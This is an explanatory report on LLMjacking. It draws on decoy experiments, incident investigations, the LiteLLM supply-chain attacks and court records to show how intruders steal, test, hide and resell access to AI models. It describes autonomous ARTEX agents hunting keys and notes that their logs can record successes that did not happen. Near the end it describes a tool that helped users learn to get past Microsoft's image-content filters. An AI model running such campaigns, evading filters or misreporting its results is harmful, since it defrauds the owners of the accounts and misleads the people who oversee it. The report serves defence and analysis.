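Some attackers nevertheless stole access to the models they used. AWS reports on its security blog that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, agents running on ARTEX sent requests to MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys. The decoys were posing as language model endpoints, and the agents were using them as their own model. The requests included the agents' operating memory from live campaigns.

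A language model keeps nothing between requests, so an agent must send its instructions and a record of what it has done so far with each one. An attacker who connects an agent to a decoy therefore reveals the plan of the attack to whoever runs the decoy. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that Amazon received agents' instructions, tool-use history and recorded findings from work against hundreds of targets.

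One campaign, the subject of Baba Aissa's (2026) French article *Pirater pour survivre* ("hacking to survive"), was devoted to stealing AI keys. The agents searched the internet for exposed gateways, such as LiteLLM and One API, and for tools for building AI applications, such as Dify and Langflow, which also store provider keys. They mostly got in through ordinary weaknesses, including unfinished installations, management pages without a login, and default passwords. The agents took the stored keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The attackers ran their agents through a gateway supplied by that pool, so the agents were using stolen keys to search for more.

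The agents graded their finds as level 1 for a lead, level 2 for a key that had made a working call, and level 3 for a measurable gain, such as a balance to spend or data to read. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as having little value, presumably because others would have found them first. This rule is surprising because half of the working credentials in Truffle Security's count had been public for over two years. Attackers who follow it pass over many working credentials, though perhaps not many that give access to a model. The rule doesn't contradict the month-long wait in the Stony Brook study, since someone had already checked those keys while they were new.

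Amazon's evidence is unusual because it shows what attackers do after a theft. It comes from notes recorded by the attackers' own software agents, which can record successes that didn't happen. It also covers only attackers who were willing to send their plans to an unknown server in exchange for a free model. A second campaign in the same records, for example, used deepfake video against the identity checks of two cryptocurrency exchanges, and the checks rejected every recorded attempt. The records may miss more careful criminals.

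Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an earlier case, in which an attacker pointed an agent at a decoy endpoint and told it that it had full authorisation to test its targets. One target was a well-established French auction site. The agent was repeatedly ordered to retry, which suggests that a person was directing it. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. In a related experiment by the security company Sekoia, an intruder stole the credentials on a decoy server for Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, and tried to misuse the server's AI agent.

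### Open endpoints with no key to steal

Amazon's decoys attracted people who wanted free access to a model. Intruders can also get this without stealing a key, because many organisations run freely downloadable models on their own computers and leave them open to the internet. Many use Ollama, a program that doesn't require a login by default. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) notes that one search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers. An intruder on such a server uses the owner's computing power instead of running up a bill with a model developer, and usually gets a weaker model than the leading hosted ones.

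To see who visits, the team built a honeypot that imitates Ollama and ran four copies for 84 days, from June to September 2026. Two were in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In each place, one copy gave fixed answers, and the other kept track of its visitors and could handle simple requests such as repeating a phrase or doing a sum. None of the copies ran a language model. They also imitated the delays of a real server, including the 50 seconds or so it takes to load a different model.

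They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated software finding the server, identifying it and checking which models it had. The typical address sent two or three requests. A smaller number of visitors tried to do harm, for instance by installing cryptocurrency miners, tampering with the model list or overloading the server. Others tried to get the supposed model to reveal information or use tools for them.

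In the Stony Brook study of leaked keys, too, about half of the addresses looked once and stopped. But someone eventually spent all the money on the AI keys, while little of the traffic to the fake Ollama servers was serious use of a model. Lower demand may explain this difference, since a free small model is less valuable than a paid frontier one. The design of the honeypots is at least as good an explanation, because they gave canned answers to real questions and a visitor who wanted a working model had no reason to stay.

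A few visitors can also dominate a decoy's totals. In the *OllamaDrama* data, one address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that attempts to attack AI systems rose by about 800% in six months on Amazon's decoys. The number of attackers may have grown far less if the same people automated their scans.

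### Thefts that decoys miss

Decoys are almost useless for estimating total losses, because a thief can take only what the researchers have put into the account, and sensible researchers keep that sum small. Real losses can be thousands of times larger. Thieves used a key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for three weeks and consumed $600,000 in credits (Mascellino, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, 2026).

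Multiplying the share of decoys that thieves used by the number of leaked keys would also be a wrong way to estimate how many keys were abused. In the first Stony Brook round that share was 100% for AWS keys, but those were new keys in a place that bots watch constantly. Demir and colleagues found working keys that had been on websites for 12 months on average. Thieves may search web pages less eagerly than Docker Hub, or they may use some keys so lightly that the owners never notice. It may also be that owners had already revoked most of the abused keys, and the researchers found only those that remained.

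Decoy experiments also can't measure targeted theft, because someone who wants access to a particular company's models can send malware to an employee or bribe a contractor without ever looking for a key in a public image. The decoys attracted people who would take anyone's key. Those people probably include few of the most capable thieves and few who want a restricted model.

Some visitors to decoys aren't thieves. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy endpoint that an outsider had included in a service offering "free" language models. The decoy then received a real coding session, including its history, file contents and list of tools. The programmer had probably chosen the free service without knowing where the requests went. Researchers can be fairly sure that anyone using a planted key came by it dishonestly, but they can't assume the same of visitors to an open endpoint,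 because other people can pass on its address.

Finally, decoy experiments can't distinguish an attacker who recognises the trap and leaves from one who never came. The restricted keys in the Stony Brook study suggest that scanners can already judge a key without spending anything on it, and a similar check might pick out some canaries. ARTEX, at least, doesn't seem to detect them. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that the tool touched a canary in all 59 test runs in AWS, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and supplied the ones that caught the Bedrock thief, so it has an interest in that result. It also tested only one tool, in an environment it built itself, and a patient human intruder might do better.

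## Investigations of intrusions that used victims' model access

Real accounts contain much more for an intruder to find than decoys do. Most evidence about break-ins to real accounts comes from incident investigations. A company notices a strange bill or a warning and calls in specialists, who work backwards through its logs.

Most published intrusions follow the same course. The intruder gets a credential, tests what it can reach, switches on models or creates new keys, hides the activity, uses or sells the access, and eventually loses it. Nearly every step leaves a trace, but the traces can be in different logs. A cloud platform's audit log records who made each call, when, from which address and to which model. Prompts and answers go into a separate invocation log. Amazon Bedrock customers get this log only if they switch it on, so if the victim hadn't done so, investigators can't read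 the intruder's requests, only count them.

### Sysdig's two reports from 2024

Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, traced the intrusion that gave LLMjacking its name to a server running an unpatched version of Laravel, a popular toolkit for building web applications. The intruders took cloud credentials from that server and used them to try to reach Claude 2 and Claude 3 on Bedrock. Those models are now dated, but later intruders have kept much of the method.

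The intruders' script could check credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the three big cloud providers. It sent Bedrock a request with an impossible length for the answer, and never asked the models a real question. If the credential had no access to the model, Bedrock returned an "access denied" error. If it did have access, the error was about the length, so the intruders learned, without paying for an answer, that the credential worked. The audit log records both errors, along with the account user's name and the caller's IP address. Sysdig published a rule that raises an alert on the length error, but an ordinary programming mistake would also trigger it.

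The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people use a pool of model accounts without seeing the credentials behind them. Brucato concluded that the intruders meant to sell access, which is plausible, but a group of friends sharing stolen keys could use the same program. His figure of more than $46,000 a day is a calculation of what the victim would owe if someone used the full quota in four regions around the clock, and nobody was billed that amount.

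By September, intruders who found no model enabled had begun enabling one themselves. An audit log entry in Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) shows them activating a model from AI21 Labs. They also tried to submit the form customers use to explain why they need a model, but AWS rejected it because they had left it blank. Over several months, Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July.

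Some of these intruders hadn't checked whether the invocation log was on, so Sysdig could read their prompts. About 95% of the prompts were for role-play, mostly sexual. One user was a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a diploma project about a chatbot, when sanctions kept Russians from buying access. The 95% figure leaves out intruders who avoided logged accounts, for example by using OAI Reverse Proxy, which rejects AWS keys whose owners have logging switched on.

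### The Google and Mandiant investigation

The fullest recent account is *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published on 2 November 2026. It draws on cases across several clouds and model providers, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

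*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Google contrasts these charges with those from cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on a victim's machines and the costs build up gradually. It expects criminals to favour model access over mining from now on.

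### Getting a credential

Intruders most often got in through exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These included cloud access keys, service account keys, active login sessions and GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular programmer. One intruder used a stolen GitHub token to read a company's private code and then apparently exploited a flaw in a web application running in its cloud. Others took over employees' cloud identities and generated new access keys, which work without the extra proof of identity that multi-factor authentication requires at login. Some found model API keys in public code.

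These routes leave different traces. Creating an access key produces an entry in the cloud's audit log, and the code host may record when someone copies a private repository. Someone who copies a key from public code leaves nothing in the victim's own logs until they use the key.

An intruder that Google tracks as UNC6993 stole login sessions from people who had not mishandled a key. UNC6993 ran a web page that looked like a portal for joining a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to the genuine website of a model service and asked them to copy a block of data from there and paste it into the portal. The data contained the visitor's active access token. The portal then sent the token to the service, which accepted the portal's requests as the visitor's.

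Multi-factor authentication and checking the login page's address don't help here, because the visitor completes the login on the genuine page before handing over the resulting token. The victim's logs are likely to show only an existing session continuing from an unfamiliar address, with no failed password or new login. Staff can still protect themselves by refusing to paste a token into any page that asks for one.

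Three days after Google's report, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described intruders who had automated this work. They used ARTEX, the tool whose agents had reported to Amazon's decoys, to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. An OAuth application is a program that an organisation has registered and allowed to act within its cloud services. It can sign in with its own secret, without a person approving the login. Agents that found such a secret took over the application and carried out further actions inside the organisation.

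Microsoft's finding concerns break-ins in general, but it matters for model access because an intruder could use the secret of an application with broad permissions to turn on a model and create a model key. The sign-in records will show the application signing in from a new place, but this is easy to miss because many applications sign in all day.

Agents also make the search much faster. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a financially motivated intruder used a team of agents to take thousands of credentials in under six hours. A person would still have to decide which credentials were worth using, or leave that to the agents too.

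### Testing what it can reach

The thieves in Google's cases tested model keys differently from those Sysdig saw. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, explains that they requested answers one token long. The test Sysdig saw in 2024 produced an unusual error that defenders could search for. The newer test produces a normal answer, costs almost nothing and uses too little volume to trigger most alerts. Defenders have to look for a pattern instead, such as an unknown address making a run of requests for one-token answers. This method will produce some false alarms, because companies' own software may also send tiny requests to check that a model is working.

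The Stony Brook decoys suggested that weeks could pass between testing and use. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen much faster cases. Thieves added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim found and stopped the abuse. Thieves may start using large accounts sooner than small ones. Unit 42's cases also tend to leave out keys that thieves tested but never used, because victims are unlikely to call an investigator about them.

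Besides looking for models, the intruders in Google's cases listed the available services region by region, searched the victim's code for passwords, and queried its databases for more credentials. They also read access logs to find credentials for the victim's other clouds. Where a service account could issue tokens for other accounts, they used it to get temporary credentials for more powerful ones, then took passwords and API keys from the victim's secret store. Duggan adds that intruders used a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway to turn limited keys into administrator keys.

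Another intrusion that Sysdig investigated began with AWS credentials in publicly readable storage. The intruder gained higher privileges in less than ten minutes and moved through 19 AWS identities. They then used models on Bedrock and started GPU servers to train their own models. If the owner had noticed only the Bedrock charges and replaced one key, the intruder would still have had the other identities. The audit log is the main record of such movement, provided that the company has set it to record who reads data as well as who changes settings.

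### Switching on models and creating keys

In several of Google's cases, the intruder used model services that the victim had never activated. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore get a large AI bill, and it is unlikely to be watching for one. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* gives two examples. UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable the related services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another intruder signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models.

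A defender has the best chance of catching an intruder at this stage. Activating a model, accepting its terms of sale and creating a key are administrative actions that the audit log records by name, and most companies do them rarely. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security event. According to Duggan, Google also lists the log entries to watch for on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. The advice doesn't help when an intruder has a working key to a model the company already uses, because the intruder can then skip this stage.

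It may also fail in a case that Duggan recalls from October, in which attackers linked their own cloud projects to victims' billing and ran a model at the victims' expense. Logs of those requests would presumably belong to the attackers' projects, so the victim would have to notice a change in the billing settings or wait for the charges.

### Staying hidden

In 2024, Sysdig saw intruders first avoid accounts with invocation logging and later switch the logging off. This hides the prompts, but the audit log still records the requests and the models they went to. It also records when someone switches off invocation logging, which few employees have an innocent reason to do.

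Intruders were also using a new way to send requests to Bedrock within 30 days of AWS introducing it. The audit log records these requests under a different name from the old ones, so a company whose alerts covered only the old name would have missed them.

According to Unit 42, a thief with a privileged developer's account can also remove the spending limit and turn off usage alerts. The victim may then have no warning until the regular bill arrives. These changes may also leave log entries, but someone has to read the logs to notice them.

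Some intruders set up other ways to get back in, in case the victim revokes their first credential. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), reports that intruders created hidden accounts and added SSH keys, which let a person log in to a server without a password. An administrator checking a long list of users could easily mistake a hidden account for an ordinary one. The account's creation date is a better clue than its name, because the intruder must have created the account after getting in.

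The intruder who had signed up victims for premium models used a method that Google calls "burn and rotate", continually creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the requests were costing. An investigator would later find requests from many identities that no longer exist, perhaps none of them with alarming use. An alert set for each account separately could miss the whole theft, but the rapid creation and deletion of accounts is much easier to spot.

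### LLM mixers and Jet Night

Google found that some groups specialise in breaking in and others in making money from the access. In one investigation, two groups worked together in this way. Google calls a business that sells this access an LLM mixer. It works much like a company's gateway, except that its provider keys are stolen, so the model company bills the keys' owners for the subscribers' usage.

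Mixers don't need to write much software. Google and Unit 42 both found them using new-api, an open-source gateway that anyone can install for lawful purposes. Investigators can't trace requests past the mixer using the victim's logs, which contain the address of the mixer's server and don't show whether the requests came from a few subscribers or thousands. If the invocation log was on, the mixture of languages and subjects might suggest roughly how many subscribers there were, but not who they were.

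The best-known mixer is Jet Night, which offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. Duggan puts the price of a comparable legitimate plan at $100 to $250. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), Google believes Jet Night runs on stolen keys. The low price supports this, since Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay a $1 million bill at full price. But a low price alone doesn't prove theft, because a reseller can also cut its costs by sending customers' prompts to a cheaper model than the one they paid for, a practice Unit 42 warns buyers about.

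In the case that made Jet Night known, someone made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and the victim organisation faced nearly $1 million in token costs. Duggan and Antipov connect both figures with Jet Night, while Sugue reports them as if they might come from separate cases. The costs more likely built up over a longer period, because Google's headline figure for one day is "exceeding $100,000", which would be oddly low if a victim had lost nearly ten times as much in eight hours. If the costs did all come from those eight hours, the average call cost almost $2. That is possible for an agent that sends a long history with every request, since $2 buys 150,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2.

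Other reported speeds also call for caution. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May in which the security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The input limit on Anthropic's highest standard tier would allow that many only if they averaged no more than about 40 tokens each. The requests may have been tiny, the account may have had unusually high limits, or the service may have refused most of them. TechRadar claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, which is much faster than Google's own figure of more than $100,000 in a day.

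One intruder in Google's report ran the resale equipment inside the victim's own cloud instead of selling through a separate mixer. The intruder set up publicly reachable proxies there that offered several developers' models under an invented brand, D1337-KAIROS. When proxies run inside a company's cloud, their model requests come from the company's own servers, so a rule that accepts keys only from the company's addresses wouldn't stop them. The company would have to notice the new servers or the outside traffic reaching them. The same intruder also installed a backdoor that used a language model to work out how to carry out its instructions and then ran the resulting commands on the victim's machine.

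### Losing access

Revoking a credential or closing an account ends the access it gave. The intruder may have created extra keys, hidden accounts and SSH keys in the meantime, though, and revoking one credential doesn't remove them. If the strange requests stop and then resume under another identity, the clean-up was incomplete. Investigators therefore try to list everything the intruder created after getting in, which is hard if the company doesn't keep its logs for long enough.

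Losing one victim's account has little effect on a mixer. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* explains that sellers run several accounts behind one proxy so that the service continues if one fails. Jet Night did, however, post outage notices on its Telegram channel. Too many of its keys may have stopped working at those times, though the outages could also have had ordinary technical causes.

Unit 42 thinks that the credentials taken by Shai-Hulud and similar malware could supply such resellers for years. A mixer can't use a stolen key once its owner has revoked it, but the counts of exposed keys suggest that many owners never revoke theirs.

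### Who calls an investigator

Duggan points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss. The bills of $100,000 a day and $1 million in total come from large cases that Google chose to present, so they don't show how common LLMjacking is or what it usually costs.

Investigators also see a theft only if the victim notices it and can pay for help. A thief who takes $200 worth of answers a month from a company that spends $2 million on models will probably never appear in a report. A mixer that spreads its requests over enough keys could go unnoticed for a long time. Small victims are missing because they can't pay for an investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google Cloud customer named Davies got an $18,000 bill after a thief sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key. He was still talking to Google's support staff when another A$15,000 in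 charges appeared. His case is public because he told the story himself. Investigators therefore know most about noticeably large or fast thefts from large companies.

Adding up the published cases wouldn't give a reliable minimum either. Google and Unit 42 each describe a case with nearly $1 million in charges and a reseller running new-api. Neither names the victim, so they may be describing the same company. The amounts are also charges, which can be higher than the final loss if a provider cancels part of the bill, although Unit 42 warns that victims have very little recourse.

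All of these investigators sell protection against the problem they describe. Unit 42's account opens and closes with advertisements for Palo Alto Networks' products, and Brucato recommends Sysdig's software for detecting the attack. Google sells Mandiant's services as well as the models and cloud accounts that intruders misuse, so it has more commercial reason to emphasise how customers handle their keys than to emphasise its own default settings. Those defaults can matter just as much, as when old Google Maps keys began to work for Gemini.

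The security companies' commercial interest gives more reason to doubt the scale their reports suggest than the attackers' methods they describe. Sysdig published the log entries from its 2024 cases, so any AWS customer can search for the same entries. Competing companies have also described the same practices, including pooling credentials, reselling access through proxies and tampering with logs.

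## Post-mortems of attacks on gateways that hold many keys

The agents that reported to Amazon's decoys were searching for gateways because a single gateway can hold the keys to every model a company uses. Much of the evidence about attacks on gateways comes from post-mortems that companies publish after attacks on their own systems. The companies often admit mistakes that outside investigators would have struggled to find, but they can also play down the damage.

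### Why companies run gateways

Suppose the insurer from the first section now has 40 programs that use Claude, GPT and Gemini. A gateway lets every program send the same kind of request to the same address, so the insurer's programmers don't have to write requests in three formats and keep keys from three companies in up to 40 places. Companies use LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, mainly so they can change model suppliers without rewriting their programs, manage keys and costs centrally, and spread traffic between models, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

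A gateway only has to check the internal keys it hands out, so it can store them as hashes, which can't be turned back into the keys. But it replaces the internal key with a provider's key in every request it forwards, so it must be able to recover the provider's key. Encrypting the stored provider keys helps if someone steals a copy of the database, but not if an intruder controls the running gateway, which can decrypt them.

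### The March packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two infected versions of the LiteLLM gateway to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malware in the gateway's code. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody opened LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, where many programs keep their API keys.

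The attackers got in through a compromised copy of Trivy, a tool that scans software for weaknesses. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's two top executives, explains that LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without requiring a specific version. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, where it could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs considers the attack part of a campaign by a group known as TeamPCP, which had already reached several other software suppliers.

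FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM to reach models from many providers, discovered the infection partly by luck. A plugin in an engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 as one of its components. The malware launched Python, which ran the malware again, and the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. Without the bug, the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

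LiteLLM states that the infected packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report an hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the download records. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the infected versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000, even if every user had taken the newest version. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports just over 40,000 downloads, which would fit the shorter period.

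The number of victims is harder to estimate, since one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. The pipeline figure is higher than PyPI's total download count for the releases. Companies' internal copies of the package could explain the difference, but both figures describe possible exposure rather than confirmed theft.

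The attack did not affect companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the image pinned its components to specific versions. Many of the March victims may, like FutureSearch, have had LiteLLM inside another program rather than running it as a gateway.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until a new release was ready. Those versions were free of the malware, but the more recent of them had another serious flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as affecting every version from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7. When the gateway checked a caller's key, it put the key's text directly into a database command. An attacker without a valid key could therefore send text that the database treated as instructions, and read the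 credentials stored there.

Dholakia and Jaff had written in March that, based on their investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. The flaw was already in the software then. Their investigators had compared old releases with the public code and looked for traces of the malware, which can't reveal a mistake by LiteLLM's own programmers.

*U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers were using the flaw by the end of April, days after it became public. On 8 May, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies until 11 May to deal with it.

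NVD (2026) records that CISA added a second LiteLLM flaw on 8 June, with a deadline two weeks later. This one did require a key, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) explains that the gateway checked only whether the key was valid, not what its holder was allowed to do, so any internal key was enough to run commands on the gateway's server. Companies hand out internal keys freely because a leaked one is supposed to do little harm. Until a company installed version 1.83.7, which fixed this flaw too, an intern's key could be enough to take over the server and, from there, steal the provider keys.

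Attackers may also want a gateway for something other than its keys. In July, *'Cryptomining can be a lucrative post-compromise activity in cloud environments'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers were hijacking gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock to mine cryptocurrency. A language model is no use for mining, so they presumably wanted the computing power of the gateway's server or of other machines in the same cloud account. A company that monitored only its model bill could miss this. On 14 October, Fadilpašić's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reported further flaws in LiteLLM, and users were again told to update immediately.

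### The key from May

A week later, updating at once was the wrong thing to do, because on 21 October LiteLLM's own release system published an infected version, 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a file that a LiteLLM programmer had put in a public code repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

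An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The agents in Amazon's records would have dismissed it as too old to be worth much. The internal system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub had issued the token after the owner completed two-factor authentication, so the attacker did not have to pass that check. The attacker used the token to extract more credentials from the build system, including two engineers' tokens, and searched LiteLLM's other internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

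Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish, so that fixes could go out faster. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

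After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its releases so that users could verify where they came from. Signatures would have exposed the March packages, which the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* ("LiteLLM 1.107.0 was a credential stealer") that signing didn't help in October, because the official system built and signed the infected version. This time the official Docker images were infected too, and the malware copied provider keys directly from the gateway's database.

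| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First weakness | a compromised scanner | a leaked key that nobody revoked |
| Route to users | direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | more than 119,000 | about 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | clean | infected |

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) attributes the October download count to the security company Wiz. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could reach. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, although a company that found unexplained charges on its AI bill might never connect them to LiteLLM. Australian police have charged two men over alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group blamed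 for the March attack, but the October attacker has not been identified.

### "Black October"

A gateway usually holds one organisation's keys to many providers, but a developer platform, which runs other companies' software, can hold the keys of thousands of organisations because customers store them as environment variables. The Wiz report *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents in October, including Fireworks AI, Railway and Warp. One of them, Zeabur, is closing down because of its incident.

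Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind the incidents. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Railway blamed a weakness in its build system, and Warp blamed an outside supplier. The public reports all describe intruders hunting for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. OpenCode and CommandCode believe the thieves wanted the access for distillation. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, also describes hackers collecting AI access tokens for LLMjacking.

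The evidence doesn't establish that "Black October" was a single campaign, though the name suggests one. In *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), Wiz counts another twenty related incidents by 23 November, but warns that several unrelated operators use ARTEX and that its appearance in an attack doesn't identify the attacker. Better tools and a ready market for stolen access could have led many thieves to the same kind of target at about the same time.

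Wiz's best evidence is its record of two companies' AWS keys after a breach at one of the platforms, which Wiz doesn't name. Both keys had been used heavily from that platform's servers. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested them from a home internet address, in a one-minute sweep through several organisations' keys. A request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and then one for Claude Opus 5.5 worked.

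For days afterwards, each key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, so a single program was probably checking that both still worked. On the fourth day, someone tried one of the keys on models from many developers and looked up the account's limits. The key was then used for about 800,000 calls to Bedrock in 30 hours, or seven a second, until somebody shut it off. About 90% of the calls succeeded. Amazon's rate limits turned away only about 6%, because the key's permissions allowed requests to run in any of Amazon's regions, which spread the load.

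This is the same sequence of checking, waiting and draining that the Stony Brook researchers saw with their decoys, but with a real company's key. Their data showed no activity during the waiting period, but here the owner had four days of small warnings, as calls came from somewhere else using a key that had always been used from one platform's servers.

### Whether a gateway is worth the risk

The strongest argument for gateways is that without them, programmers copy provider keys into laptops, build systems and apps, and those copies often end up in public, as counts of exposed keys show. With a gateway, programmers use internal keys instead. If a thief takes one from a laptop, the company can cancel it without disturbing anyone else. The thief can use it only through the gateway, which logs every request and may limit the key to a small budget. If the gateway accepts connections only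 from the company's network, the key is nearly useless to an outsider.

But those budgets and logs cover only requests that pass through the gateway. Someone who steals the provider's key can send requests straight to the provider. This runs up the bill, but nothing unusual appears in the gateway's logs. An intruder who controls the gateway gets all the keys and traffic. A gateway therefore makes small leaks less harmful but a rare break-in much worse, and a forgotten gateway that is open to the internet is worse than none. Using a gateway is probably still a good trade for a company that would otherwise give unrestricted keys to hundreds of programs, provided that it treats the gateway as one of its most sensitive servers.

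Keeping the gateway off the public internet would have stopped outsiders from using the database flaw, but not an intruder already inside the company's network. It also wouldn't have kept out the infected packages, which the victims' own systems downloaded. PyPI recommends guarding against such packages with lock files, which make a system install only the exact versions the company has already chosen. PyPI estimates from the March downloads that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. It also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any package less than, say, three days old. PyPI removed both sets of infected packages within three hours, so a one-day cooldown would have blocked them.

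Waiting to update is also risky. A company that stayed on version 1.82.6 avoided the malware in March but was open to attack through the database flaw in April. PyPI therefore advises pairing a cooldown with a scanner for known flaws, and notes that two popular updating tools skip the cooldown for security fixes by default.

The most useful safeguards are probably those that limit what a stolen provider key can do, because they still work after the gateway has failed. A company can set spending caps with the provider as well as in the gateway, and give each key access only to the models and regions it needs. If the provider allows it, the company can also restrict the key to requests from the gateway's address. The thief in Wiz's case, who called from a home internet connection, would then have had to break into the platform's servers again for every request.

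## Court records and audits of the market in resold access

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 gives more detail than victims' logs about the sellers of stolen access, their software and the people they supplied. The logs show little about who buys from resellers such as Jet Night.

### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, names four people: Arian Yadegarnia, Alan Krysiak, Ricky Yuen and Phát Phùng Tấn. They appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam respectively.

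Microsoft's blog post about the case, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, divides the group into three tiers. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels. Users made the images.

The complaint describes two tools. One, de3u, gave users a simple form for requesting images, so they didn't need to write code. The other was a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, the program Sysdig had found in the 2024 intrusion it investigated. Requests went from de3u to the proxy, which passed them to Microsoft with a stolen key and sent back the image. Microsoft's filters could reject a prompt or reword it before it reached DALL·E. According to Microsoft, de3u tried to prevent the rewording and told the user when a prompt had failed, which helped the group learn to get around the filters.

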